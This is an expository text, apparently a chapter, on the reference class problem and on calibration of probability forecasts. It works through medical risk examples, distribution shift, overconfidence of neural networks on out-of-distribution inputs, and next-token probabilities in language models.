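The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) separated the metaphysical question of whether an event has a single true probability from the epistemic question of which class a person should use. He argued that the reference class problem affects other theories of probability as well as frequentism, and that we should treat conditional probabilities as basic. On this view, John Smith has a probability of living to 61 only given some condition, such as being an Englishman of 50 with consumption. Höltgen objects that even this condition does not fix a number, because two mortality tables for such men can have different death rates.

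### Why frequentism has no number for Sam

Hájek has also published long lists of objections to frequentism. The best known concerns a coin tossed only once. Finite frequentism also implies that Sam's risk of death falls if another patient in Sam's group recovers, although nothing about Sam has changed.

One recovery does not change the limiting frequency in an endless sequence. But Hájek objects that a fair coin could in principle land heads on every toss forever, giving a limiting frequency of 1 even though the probability is 0.5. Some events do not belong to any obvious sequence. A statistical model of the weather might contain a correlation between the noon temperatures in Greenwich and New York on one day in September 2020. To interpret this correlation as a frequency, one would have to imagine many independent reruns of the history of the Earth's weather, which Dawid finds closer to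 science fiction than to science.

Even where a limiting frequency exists, it can be the wrong probability for the next case. Dawid gives the example of an urn that starts with one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The share of red draws always approaches a limit, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and depends largely on the early draws. But the chance that the first draw is red is always 1/2. Now let red stand for passing an exam and green for failing it, and suppose Karl can retake the exam as often as he likes, gaining confidence with each pass and losing some with each failure. His long-run pass rate depends on results he does not have yet, so it can hardly be his chance of passing at the first attempt.

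### Designers choose the class

A classifier gives the same score to all cases with the same input values, so the inputs determine which cases count as alike. People usually choose those inputs because they are available, cheap to collect and known to be relevant.

In May 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the New York Times about her preventive double mastectomy. She carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, and her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. She also wrote that the risk is different for each woman, which suggests that she took the number as her own. Dawid traces it to the website of Myriad Genetics, which gave people with a mutation in BRCA1 or BRCA2 a risk of "up to 87%" of developing breast cancer by the age of 70. So the figure was a frequency in the class of people with a mutation in either gene, and probably the top of a range. It took no account of anything else about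 Jolie. Dawid asks whether she or her doctors were right to treat it as her individual risk.

The choice of inputs can also decide who gets treatment. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) describes a tool from the US National Cancer Institute that estimates a woman's probability of invasive breast cancer in the next five years. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, which issues treatment guidelines, recommends routine surveillance if this probability is below 0.017 and some form of aggressive treatment if it is higher. The tool uses the number of a woman's first-degree relatives (mother, sisters and daughters) who have had breast cancer, but not how many first-degree relatives she has in total, their ages, or how old they were when they fell ill. A woman whose only sister had breast cancer at 35 therefore gets the same estimate as an otherwise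 identical woman with five sisters, one of whom had it at 80.

The tool also leaves out aunts and grandmothers, whom the model by Claus, Risch and Thompson (1994) includes. A woman with several affected aunts could have an estimated risk below 0.017 in one model and above it in the other, and both models could still be calibrated, because each averages over a different class of women.

### Ovarian cancer and 59,400 models

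Models that use the same inputs can still give the same case different probabilities. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much one patient's estimated risk varies between reasonable models. They started with 1,122 patients who had surgery for an ovarian tumour at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium, and set aside 100 for testing. They used the other 1,022 to generate 100,000 synthetic patients, so that they could draw large training samples. The models estimated the probability that a tumour was malignant, as 37% of them were.

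Their preferred model was a logistic regression with six inputs: the patient's age, the tumour's diameter, its share of solid tissue, the level of the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had certain growths with blood flow. They first fitted this model to 100 different training samples, keeping everything else fixed. For each test patient, they measured the disagreement among the 100 estimated risks by the 95% range, the gap between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The average range fell from 0.22 with 400 patients in each training sample to 0.04 with 10,000.

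Then they varied the other choices that a research team makes:

- 33 versions of the model, including random forests and boosted trees (methods that combine many decision trees);
- 6 ways of defining tumour size and solid tissue and of filling in missing values;
- 3 hospitals as the source of training patients, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö.

These make 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 combinations. Using 100 training sets for each combination gave 59,400 models at every sample size. Each model estimated the risk for the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training patients, the range of a patient's estimates still averaged 0.39, so a typical patient could get 0.10 from one model and 0.49 from another. For one patient the range was 0.99.

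Guidelines for this disease often recommend specialised surgery when the risk is at least 0.1. On average, 11% of the models trained on 10,000 patients put a patient's risk on the other side of that threshold from the majority, only slightly fewer than the 12% of models trained on 400 patients. The models performed well on the test patients as a whole. When one patient with cancer and one without it were picked at random, the models gave the higher risk to the patient with cancer 92% to 93% of the time on average.

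The 0.39 range depends on which 594 combinations the researchers listed, so it is not a confidence interval. It would be wider if the list included more careless choices and narrower if it included only the best ones. Part of it also comes from applying models trained on patients from Rome and Malmö to patients in Leuven. But the experiment is conservative in one respect, because all the models started from the same six inputs. If some teams had added a genetic test or left out CA125, the reference class would have changed.

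This disagreement between models is also different from uncertainty about the outcome, though people sometimes confuse the two. In a debate about tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming violent, Hart and colleagues (2007) used the example of a card game that the player wins unless the dealer deals a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. They calculated that for a single deal the margin of error around this 75% runs from 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects this because the 75% is known exactly, even though the player either wins or loses on any one deal. For the ovarian patients, the probability itself is uncertain, and knowing it would still leave the outcome uncertain.

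### Meaningless, or a degree of belief

For the frequentist von Mises, the 87% would be a fact about a class of women, and a "probability of cancer" for Jolie would have no meaning. This view has the advantage that one can check every probability. It seems unhelpful to a patient deciding about surgery, but a frequentist can answer that the doctor follows a rule, such as operating on everyone above a certain risk, and that one can judge the rule by its results in the class. That is a good answer for a hospital but a worse one for Jolie, because she made the decision only once.

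People who take probabilities as degrees of belief need a reason to adopt the frequency in one particular group as Jolie's probability. Bruno de Finetti found a condition, exchangeability, under which they should. Your beliefs about a series of coin tosses are exchangeable if any two sequences with the same numbers of heads and tails seem equally likely to you. De Finetti proved that you must then be certain that the share of heads approaches some limit, and that if you learned the limit, you would have to adopt it as your probability for each toss.

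Exchangeability requires much less than identical conditions. Students in a class can differ greatly in ability, and their exam results are still exchangeable for someone who doesn't know who the able ones are. But once you know that Karl is particularly bright, the results are no longer exchangeable for you, and the share of students who fail is no longer the right probability that he will fail. Doctors nearly always know something about their patient that sets her apart from the others in the statistics, so the frequency in the group is rarely exactly the probability they should assign to her outcome.

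Dawid therefore works in the opposite direction. He lets a forecaster give each case any probability, based on the information available beforehand, and then compares the forecasts with the outcomes. A theorem he proved in 1982 justifies requiring calibration. It shows that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent must be certain that the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run, both overall and within every subset of cases selected using the same information, such as all Tuesdays after two days of rain. If the forecasts are not calibrated in such a subset, the forecaster was certain of something that did not happen, which discredits the forecasts without any appeal to true probabilities.

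This requirement determines the individual forecasts almost completely. If two forecasters use the same information and both meet it on every such subset, the difference between their forecasts shrinks to zero as the record grows. Dawid's simplest example is a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine risk categories. If a forecaster knows only an offender's category, the only forecast that meets the requirement is the actual rate of reoffending in that category.

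So Dawid claims only that a given body of information has essentially one right set of individual probabilities, if it has any. A forecaster with more information has different probabilities, which are just as right for that information. In some situations no set of forecasts passes, and where one does, there is usually no way to compute it. The theorem also concerns an endless record. With a finite one, nobody can check every subset, which is the difficulty that *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* raises about dividing classes. Höltgen adds that if the information distinguishes every case from every other, the demand can amount to calibration on single cases, which only forecasts of 0 and 1 can satisfy.

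### Numbers that belong to a method

Höltgen thinks a probability belongs to the method that produced it. Jolie's doctors treated her simply as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a frequency. Höltgen thinks they were right to call the result her risk, as long as everyone understands that they constructed it rather than discovered it. He thinks all other probabilities are constructed too. Even roulette odds depend on the method used. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted results better than odds based on the wheel's symmetry, and they used it successfully in casinos.

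On this account, the reference class problem is not really a problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and one should choose a method likely to be calibrated on the sets that matter for the decision. This seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't settle which method to use when two are both calibrated on those sets but give Jolie different probabilities. The ovarian cancer study suggests that such pairs may be common.

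Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to judge methods without a true probability, which inspired the game in which Gopalan and Hu ask an observer to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. In the version by Dwork and colleagues, the observer may also know something about the cases. Suppose a model gives all 1,000 older patients a pneumonia risk of 0.7. An observer who sees only the score and the outcome can't tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones, but one who also knows who has a cough easily can, because 90% of patients with a cough really have pneumonia, compared with about 70% in the simulated outcomes. If the observer may learn whether a case belongs to certain groups, passing the test is equivalent to being multicalibrated for those groups.

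On this view, a model is good enough if no test in some reasonable family finds a mismatch between its scores and the outcomes, even if the scores are not the true probabilities. In the fixed-label world, a score of 0.5 for everyone would pass any feasible test. Nobody in that world could have evidence for a better score, though one can still see this as a defect. A more practical objection is that somebody has to choose the family of tests, so the problem of choosing a reference class remains, although one can now require the model to satisfy many classes at once.

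### Settling a disagreement with data

When two models disagree about many individuals, the outcomes for those individuals can show which model is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this into a procedure for two parties who agree on the data. They look only at the cases where the models disagree and count how often the predicted event occurred.

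For example, the classifier that uses only age gives an older patient without a cough 0.7 and a younger patient with a cough 0.3, while the classifier that uses only cough gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The two parties find that 50% of the patients in each of these groups have pneumonia. Each corrects its classifier to 0.5 for both groups, and the classifiers now agree about everybody: 0.7 for older patients with a cough, 0.3 for younger patients without one, and 0.5 for the rest. Ordinary recalibration then raises the 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers the 0.3 to 0.1, which are the true frequencies in those groups.

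As with multicalibration, the number of such corrections is limited because each one lowers the squared error by at least a fixed amount. Suppose two models differ by at least 0.2 on at least 10% of the population. Then there is a subset of at least 5% of the population on which they differ by that much and the same model always has the higher score. In that subset, at least one model's average score must be at least 0.1 from the observed frequency. Correcting that gap lowers that model's squared error by at least 0.0005. If each model starts with a squared error of at most 0.25, there can be at most 1,000 corrections. When they end, the models differ by less than 0.2 on more than 90% of the population.

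The models can agree and still be wrong about individuals. If neither has access to the patients' temperatures, both can be wrong in the same way about those with a fever, and comparing the models will not reveal it. The procedure also needs a lot of data. As with a single histogram bin, measuring one group to within 0.05 takes up to 738 cases. If the group is 5% of the population, that means up to about 14,800 labelled patients, compared with the 1,122 at the Leuven hospital.

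For the 59,400 models, the important condition is that both parties agree on the data. This treatment can be applied when a logistic regression and a random forest disagree about Leuven patients, but if one model is for Leuven and the other for Malmö, someone must first decide which hospital's frequencies count. The same problem arises when two teams measure the tumour differently. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that making predictions about many people at once helps to reduce the reference class problem, although statistics alone cannot solve it for one individual.

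### Forecasting the total loss

These numbers are most clearly useful for repeated decisions. In Höltgen's umbrella example, someone loses 1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 by getting wet without one. If the forecast probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it. The two are equal at p = 0.25, so the person should take the umbrella when p is above 0.25.

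The table applies this rule to 100 days with calibrated forecasts.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Umbrella | Expected loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | No | 50 × 0.1 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 9 | Yes | 30 × 0.7 × 1 = 21 | 21 × 1 = 21 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | Yes | 20 × 0.2 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| All | 100 | 30 | | 40 | 40 |

The expected and actual losses are equal solely because the forecasts are calibrated. On the days without an umbrella, the actual loss is 3 times the number of rainy days, and the expected loss is 3 times the sum of the forecasts. Calibration makes that sum equal to the number of rainy days. The equality doesn't depend on knowing which days will be wet, because every wet day without an umbrella adds the same loss. The same argument applies to the dry days with an umbrella.

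Calibrated forecasts also let us calculate the losses from other rules in advance. The loss would be 70 for always carrying the umbrella, 90 for never carrying it, and 46 for carrying it only when the forecast is above 0.5. A cut-off of 0.25 therefore has the lowest actual loss, as well as the lowest expected loss, of any cut-off on the forecast.

For the cut-off at 0.25 alone, a weaker condition than calibration at every score is enough to make the expected total correct. Suppose it rains on 12 of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and on 13 of the days with a forecast of 0.8. Neither forecast is now calibrated, but over the 50 umbrella days they still add up to 25, the number of rainy days, and the expected total of 40 is still correct. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the actual total would be 58, while the expected total is 46. Comparing all cut-offs therefore requires calibration at every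 score.

The person's losses may also vary from day to day. If the loss from getting wet is 10 on days with an important meeting, the forecasts have to be calibrated separately on those days. Someone who wanted to compare every possible way of taking or leaving the umbrella over 100 days would have 2^100 options, and would need perfect forecasts of 0 or 1 to predict the loss from every option correctly.

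### Communication or better decisions

Perdomo and Recht (2025), whom Höltgen quotes, hold that the value of calibration "comes in terms of communication", and that calibration gives people a shared interpretation of the numbers but otherwise does not mean much. Höltgen replies that calibrated forecasts lead to better decisions than miscalibrated ones that separate wet from dry days equally well, and that calibrated forecasts also let people choose between policies by their expected results.

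The umbrella example supports both sides to some extent. Suppose the forecaster says 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. These forecasts separate the days just as well. A person who trusts them carries the umbrella every day, expects a loss of 44 and suffers one of 70, so the miscalibration adds 30 to the loss. But someone who ignores the meaning of the numbers and keeps a record of past losses will soon find that a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6 brings the loss back to 40. For this person calibration adds nothing, as Perdomo and Recht would expect. People with different losses need different cut-offs, and each would have to keep such a record. With calibrated forecasts, they can all work out their cut-offs from their own losses on the first day. This is a benefit of communication, but it takes the form of better decisions, so the disagreement seems to be partly about words.

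Communicating a probability also requires that people understand it, and some misunderstand even a chance of rain. In a survey cited by Dawid, Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and one woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the standard meaning as follows: when the weather is like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. The forecaster chooses the reference class in this definition, "weather like today's".

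All of this concerns many decisions with similar stakes, but Jolie faced a single decision. Höltgen concedes that calibration is too much to hope for on a small set of grave choices, such as those about treating breast cancer. A good record still gives only a weak reason to trust the next prediction. His bound on the share of misleading samples is 0.4% in his example with 500 cases, but 61% for a single case, even if one allows an error as large as 1.

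He suggests more caution in such situations, for example by giving a range instead of one number. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each of 100 patients would count as calibrated if between 10 and 50 of them had the disease. A cautious patient could then base the decision on the worse end of the range. This approach fits the ovarian tumours, where an honest prediction for many patients would be a range that includes the surgical threshold of 0.1.

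The philosopher C. S. Peirce argued in 1878 that reasoning by probabilities makes sense for someone with few trials only if their interests include the whole community's as well as their own. A hospital is in that position because it treats thousands of people under one rule. Barreñada and colleagues accordingly think that good results for patients as a group are enough to justify using a model, even though an equally useful model might recommend surgery for a patient whom the first would send home. They want doctors to tell patients about this uncertainty and decide together with them.

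## When the population changes or the input is unlike the training data

A hospital can rely on a calibrated score only while its patients come from the population in which the score was checked. Suppose 86% of the held-out patients with a certain score had pneumonia, and a screening programme for healthy adults then uses the same classifier. The 86% is still correct for the hospital's patients, but it does not describe the screened adults who get that score. Dyrland and colleagues therefore require the cases that supply the frequencies to be exchangeable with future cases. The reference class problem thus affects whole populations as well as single patients.

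*Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, distinguishes the main kinds of distribution shift.

- **Prior probability shift**, or label shift: the classes become more or less common, but the inputs within each class stay the same. Pneumonia becomes rarer, but X-rays of pneumonia look as they did before.
- **Covariate shift**: the mix of inputs changes, but cases with the same input have the same class frequencies as before.
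- **Concept shift**: the class frequencies for a given input change in an unknown way, for instance because a new disease produces similar X-rays.

### Correcting for a new base rate

The base rate is the share of positive cases in a population. Let π be the old base rate, and let a and b be the shares of positive and negative cases that get a particular score. Among cases with that score, the odds of a positive case are

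(π × a) / ((1 − π) × b) = π/(1 − π) × a/b

Under label shift, a and b stay the same because they depend only on the inputs within each class. A new base rate π′ therefore changes only the first factor, and

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

If the score was calibrated in the old population, it gives the old odds directly.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and a clinic uses it where 1% of cases are positive. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. The base-rate odds are 1 in the training data and 1/99 in the clinic, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, and the corrected score is 1/12, or about 0.083.

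Counting gives the same answer. If 18% of positive cases and 2% of negative cases get a score of 0.9, then among 5,000 of each, 900 positives and 100 negatives get that score, so 90% of the cases with that score are positive. Among 10,000 cases at the clinic, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative, so 18 positives and 198 negatives get that score, and only 18/216, or 8.3%, are positive. At this clinic, a case has an even chance of being positive only if its original score is 0.99.

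For several classes, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same rule from Bayes' theorem. The rule multiplies each score by its class's share of the new population, divides by the class's share of the training data, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the classifier with scores of 0.867 for cat, 0.117 for chicken and 0.016 for dog was trained on equal numbers of each animal, and a farmyard has 10% cats, 80% chickens and 10% dogs, the corrected scores are 0.477, 0.515 and 0.009, so the top class changes from cat to chicken.

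*Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) uses the correction to find quasars, which are much rarer in the sky than in a typical training set. Developers can also create the mismatch themselves by giving some classes extra weight in the training loss. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that these weights determine the base rate reflected in the scores. If 1% of the training examples are positive and each has a weight of 99, the network learns scores for a population with equal classes.

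When a classifier trained on equal classes is used at a base rate of 1%, the correction adds ln(1/99), or −4.6, to the logit. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that adding a constant leaves any error in the log-odds unchanged but can increase or decrease the error in the probability. For example, if the classifier gives 0.99 where the true frequency with equal classes is 0.95, the corrected score is 0.5 but the true frequency at the new base rate is 0.16, so the error grows from 0.04 to 0.34.

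The correction also fails if the distribution of inputs within a class changes. People with pneumonia in a screening programme probably have milder cases than hospital patients, and those without it probably have fewer other lung diseases. Both a and b would then change, and knowing the new base rate would not be enough to correct the scores.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the class frequencies for each input stay the same. A score that equals the conditional class probability for every input therefore stays correct. A score that is only calibrated may not, because it matches the average class frequency over the different inputs that receive it, and that average can change with the mix.

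Of the 1,000 older patients with a score of 0.7, for example, 500 had a cough and 500 did not. Pneumonia occurred in 90% of those with a cough and 50% of those without. At a clinic where 90% of the older patients with this score have a cough, the frequency of pneumonia among them is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Where only 10% have a cough, it is 0.54. The score is miscalibrated at both clinics because of grouping loss, which no calibration check could detect in the original population.

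Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that under covariate shift, the frequency at a given score stays the same exactly when the average conditional class probability among the cases with that score stays the same. Some large shifts meet this condition. In their example, each input is a single number x, the score is 1 − 0.25x², and the true frequency is 1 − 0.5|x|. The inputs follow a bell curve, and the shift moves its centre from −0.5 to 0.5. Inputs of 1 and −1 both get a score of 0.75 and both have a frequency of 0.5, so the frequency at that score is the same whichever input is more common. The classifier is as miscalibrated after the shift as before it.

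### Measurements of calibration under shift

In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on several kinds of data and tested them on increasingly altered versions. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. To test click prediction for advertisements, they replaced some of the input categories at random. The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions. They fitted the temperature for temperature scaling on unaltered held-out cases, and the ensemble averaged the scores of ten separately trained networks.

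| Data | Unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 versions, the ECE was at least 0.288 without adjustment and at least 0.180 with temperature scaling. A temperature fitted to one population corrects only the overconfidence in that population. On the advertisement data, temperature scaling made calibration worse.

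Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found larger errors on satellite and aerial images. They took 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks, kept their weights fixed and trained a new softmax layer on top for each of four classification tasks. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34.

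Calibration worsened because the scores did not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy. The ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.400 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.038 to 0.241 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Temperature scaling on 400 clear images left these figures almost unchanged, at 0.403 and 0.251. Calibration on clear images barely predicted which networks would be best calibrated under cloud, with a correlation of only 0.07 between the two rankings. Discarding the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores normally raises accuracy, but the gain shrank as the images got worse. Replacing the softmax layer with a Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

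Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as new scanners, hospitals and countries, rather than approximations such as artificial clouds. Networks that started from a large pretrained model were consistently better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. Mixing photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, into the held-out data used for recalibration also improved calibration on the shifted images, even for medical scans. Calibration on familiar images often got worse, probably because the textures lower the scores generally.

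Underconfidence can protect a network in the same way. If a network is right 86% of the time with an average top score of 0.77, and blur cuts its accuracy to 77% without changing its scores, the average gap between score and accuracy disappears. Recalibrating the scores to average 0.86 beforehand would have led to a gap of 0.09 after the blur. Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in the newer image networks that are underconfident on ImageNet. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected by the original procedure, these networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Under the most severe distortions, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, one of the newer designs, by 0.034. The newer networks lost their advantage when adapted to photographs of skin lesions, where calibration error again rose with the error rate.

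Some models have low calibration error under shift. *M-PFT* (2026) tested models trained on images together with text on four altered forms of ImageNet, including sketches and artistic renditions. The average ECE was about 0.039 without any tuning and about 0.020 with the paper's own tuning method. Under the heaviest artificial cloud, however, Lehmann and colleagues measured ECEs from 0.32 to 0.82. Calibration figures from before a shift are therefore unreliable after it, when the error can be small or large.

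### Scores far from the training data

All these altered images still resembled the originals. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, almost always give a score close to 1 for inputs far from anything in training. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The proof has four steps.

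1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network thus divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and each logit is linear within each region.
2. Take any input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
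3. In this last region, the gap between the two largest logits grows in proportion to the distance, apart from a constant. The exception is when two logits have exactly the same slope, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.
4. Softmax depends on the gaps between logits, so the top score approaches 1.

With two classes and a gap of 2 between the logits, the top score is 0.881. Ten times further out, ignoring the constant term, the gap is 20 and the score is above 0.99999999, even though the input is no more typical of the class. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by 2 only doubles the distance at which the network reaches the same score.

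Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up random noise until the network gave some class a score of 0.999. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed was 8.1. Image brightness has a maximum, so these inputs are not valid pictures and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. But when they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, 99.9% of the pictures still got a top score above 0.95. Measurements on a medical form may have no fixed maximum, so an entry in the wrong unit could have the same effect.

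In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero with distance from the training examples. Far from those examples, all the logits are nearly equal, so with three classes each softmax score is close to 1/3.

### Inputs that belong to no listed class

Even a score of 1/3 for each class is wrong for a photograph of a fox, because the frequency of cats, chickens and dogs among photographs that show only a fox is zero. Softmax cannot output three zeros, because its outputs always sum to 1. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, likewise note that networks typically give a prediction whatever the input.

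Softmax also discards information that might have revealed the problem. It uses only the differences between logits, so logits of −10, −12 and −14 produce the same scores as 4, 2 and 0: 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The lower logits may indicate little evidence for any of the three animals, but the score for cat is still 87%.

Classifiers often give high scores to inputs that belong to none of their classes. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, trained only on pictures of animals and vehicles, had an average top score of 0.949 on ordinary test pictures and 0.800 on photographs of house numbers. Ovadia and colleagues also found that most of the methods they tested gave high scores to data unrelated to the task.

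Separate sigmoid scores do not have to sum to 1. Logits of −10, −12 and −14 give three scores below 0.0001, which is sensible for a picture of a fox. But training does not ensure such logits. If every training picture shows a cat, a chicken or a dog, the cat sigmoid is trained only to separate cats from chickens and dogs, and the dog sigmoid may well give a fox a high score. Far from the data, the ReLU argument applies to each logit separately, so each sigmoid score generally approaches either 0 or 1, and several can approach 1 together.

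Fox pictures also change the frequency of dogs at a given score. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pictures with a dog score of 0.9 show dogs. If a new camera adds 500 fox pictures with the same score, the share showing dogs falls to 60%, although the classifier still gives the old pictures the same scores.

Training on examples of inputs that belong to none of the classes helps, but mostly with inputs like those examples. Hein and colleagues trained another CIFAR-10 network to give equal scores to all ten classes on noise pictures and slightly altered versions of them. Its average top score on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value, and on house numbers it fell to 0.263. On CIFAR-100 pictures, which show other kinds of objects, it stayed at 0.764.

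### Repairs with and without new labels

The data that a repair needs depend on what has stayed the same.

| What changed | What must stay the same | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Inputs within each class | The new base rate, or unlabelled new inputs |
| Mix of inputs | Class frequencies for each input | Unlabelled new inputs and the old labelled cases |
| Class frequencies for an input | Nothing in particular | Labelled new cases |
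| Unlisted classes appear | The listed classes | Examples of the new kinds, or a separate detector |

One can estimate a new base rate without labels from the classifier's old error rates. Suppose the classifier used to flag 80% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, and now flags 10.7% of all cases. If the inputs within each class are unchanged, the new base rate π′ satisfies 0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.107, so π′ is 1%. The estimate is imprecise for rare classes. With 10,000 new cases, its standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points, nearly half the estimated rate.

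Under covariate shift, one can reweight the old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs. At the clinic where 90% of older patients have a cough, each old case with a cough counts 1.8 times and each one without counts 0.2 times, which gives the correct frequency of 0.86. This works badly when some inputs are much more common than before, because a few old cases get very large weights. Reweighting fails for inputs that never occurred before.

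Dong and colleagues avoid weights by training the network so that old and new cases with the same score have the same average class probability, which an extra output layer estimates. In their hardest test, networks trained on two sets of handwritten digits had to read house numbers. For the LeNet design, the ECE was 0.619 without adjustment and 0.613 with ordinary temperature scaling. Their method, which uses unlabelled house numbers, lowered it to 0.215, while calibration with labelled house numbers gave 0.010.

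Unlabelled inputs also cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the share of older patients who have a cough rises from 50% to 60%. If this is covariate shift, the frequency of pneumonia among older patients is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If it is label shift, 64.3% of those with pneumonia and 16.7% of the others still have a cough, so the overall share can reach 60% only if 91% have pneumonia. Both explanations fit the unlabelled forms. Labels for 100 older patients from the new clinic are usually enough to tell 0.74 from 0.91, because the standard deviation of the observed frequency is at most about 0.04.

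## Next-token probabilities in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens of a fixed vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its input is the text so far. The network computes a logit for every token and applies softmax to get each token's probability of coming next. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, minimises log loss on the next token in a huge collection of text. Each position in the text is a labelled example, whose label is the token the writer put there. The result is a base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions, often with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely.

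### From tokens to phrases

The probability that a model produces a phrase is the product of the scores of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "urgent" has a score of 0.5 and "review" has a score of 0.9 after "urgent", the phrase "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A text of 100 tokens that each have a score of 0.5 has a probability of about 10^−30, however true or well written it is.

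Different phrases can also mean the same thing. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, imagines a model that assesses patients and gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the two phrases get 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the total for an urgent case is still 0.60. The model's whole probability for urgency may be higher, because other phrases can express it too. As Brom and Weigang note in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), the probabilities of any list of answers sum to at most 1, and the remainder is the probability of all other texts.

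### Three events behind one score

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", a model gives the token "Sydney" a score of 0.25. This could be the probability of three different events:

1. **Output:** the model's next token is "Sydney".
2. **Writing:** a writer whose text began with these words continued with "Sydney".
3. **Truth:** Sydney is the capital of Australia.

If the program samples from the scores without altering them, a score of 0.25 for "Sydney" is exactly the long-run frequency of that output. Ten thousand runs would produce "Sydney" about 2,500 times, even if the network had random weights. When Bridle justified log loss in 1990, he imagined a network that picks its answer at random, using its outputs as the probabilities, as language models now do.

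Many programs alter the scores before choosing a token, so the original scores don't match how often each token appears in the output. If three tokens have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces them with frequencies of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Some programs discard the least likely tokens, and others always choose the token with the highest score.

For the event that a writer produces the token, 0.25 is an estimate, good or bad, of a conditional class probability in a population of texts like those in the training collection. The statement itself is false however many writers make the mistake, so a frequency of truth requires a collection of statements, such as all the answers to which a model gives a score of 0.25. The model is calibrated at that score if a quarter of those answers are true, and this has to be checked.

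### Coins, dice and marbles

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten tasks with known odds, such as flipping a coin or picking a card. The prompts asked for only the result, so the researchers could read the answer's score directly. Both models gave "heads" a score of about 1. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered 4, with an average score of 0.96, or 0.924 when the prompt called the die fair. The probability of rolling a 4 with a fair die is 0.167.

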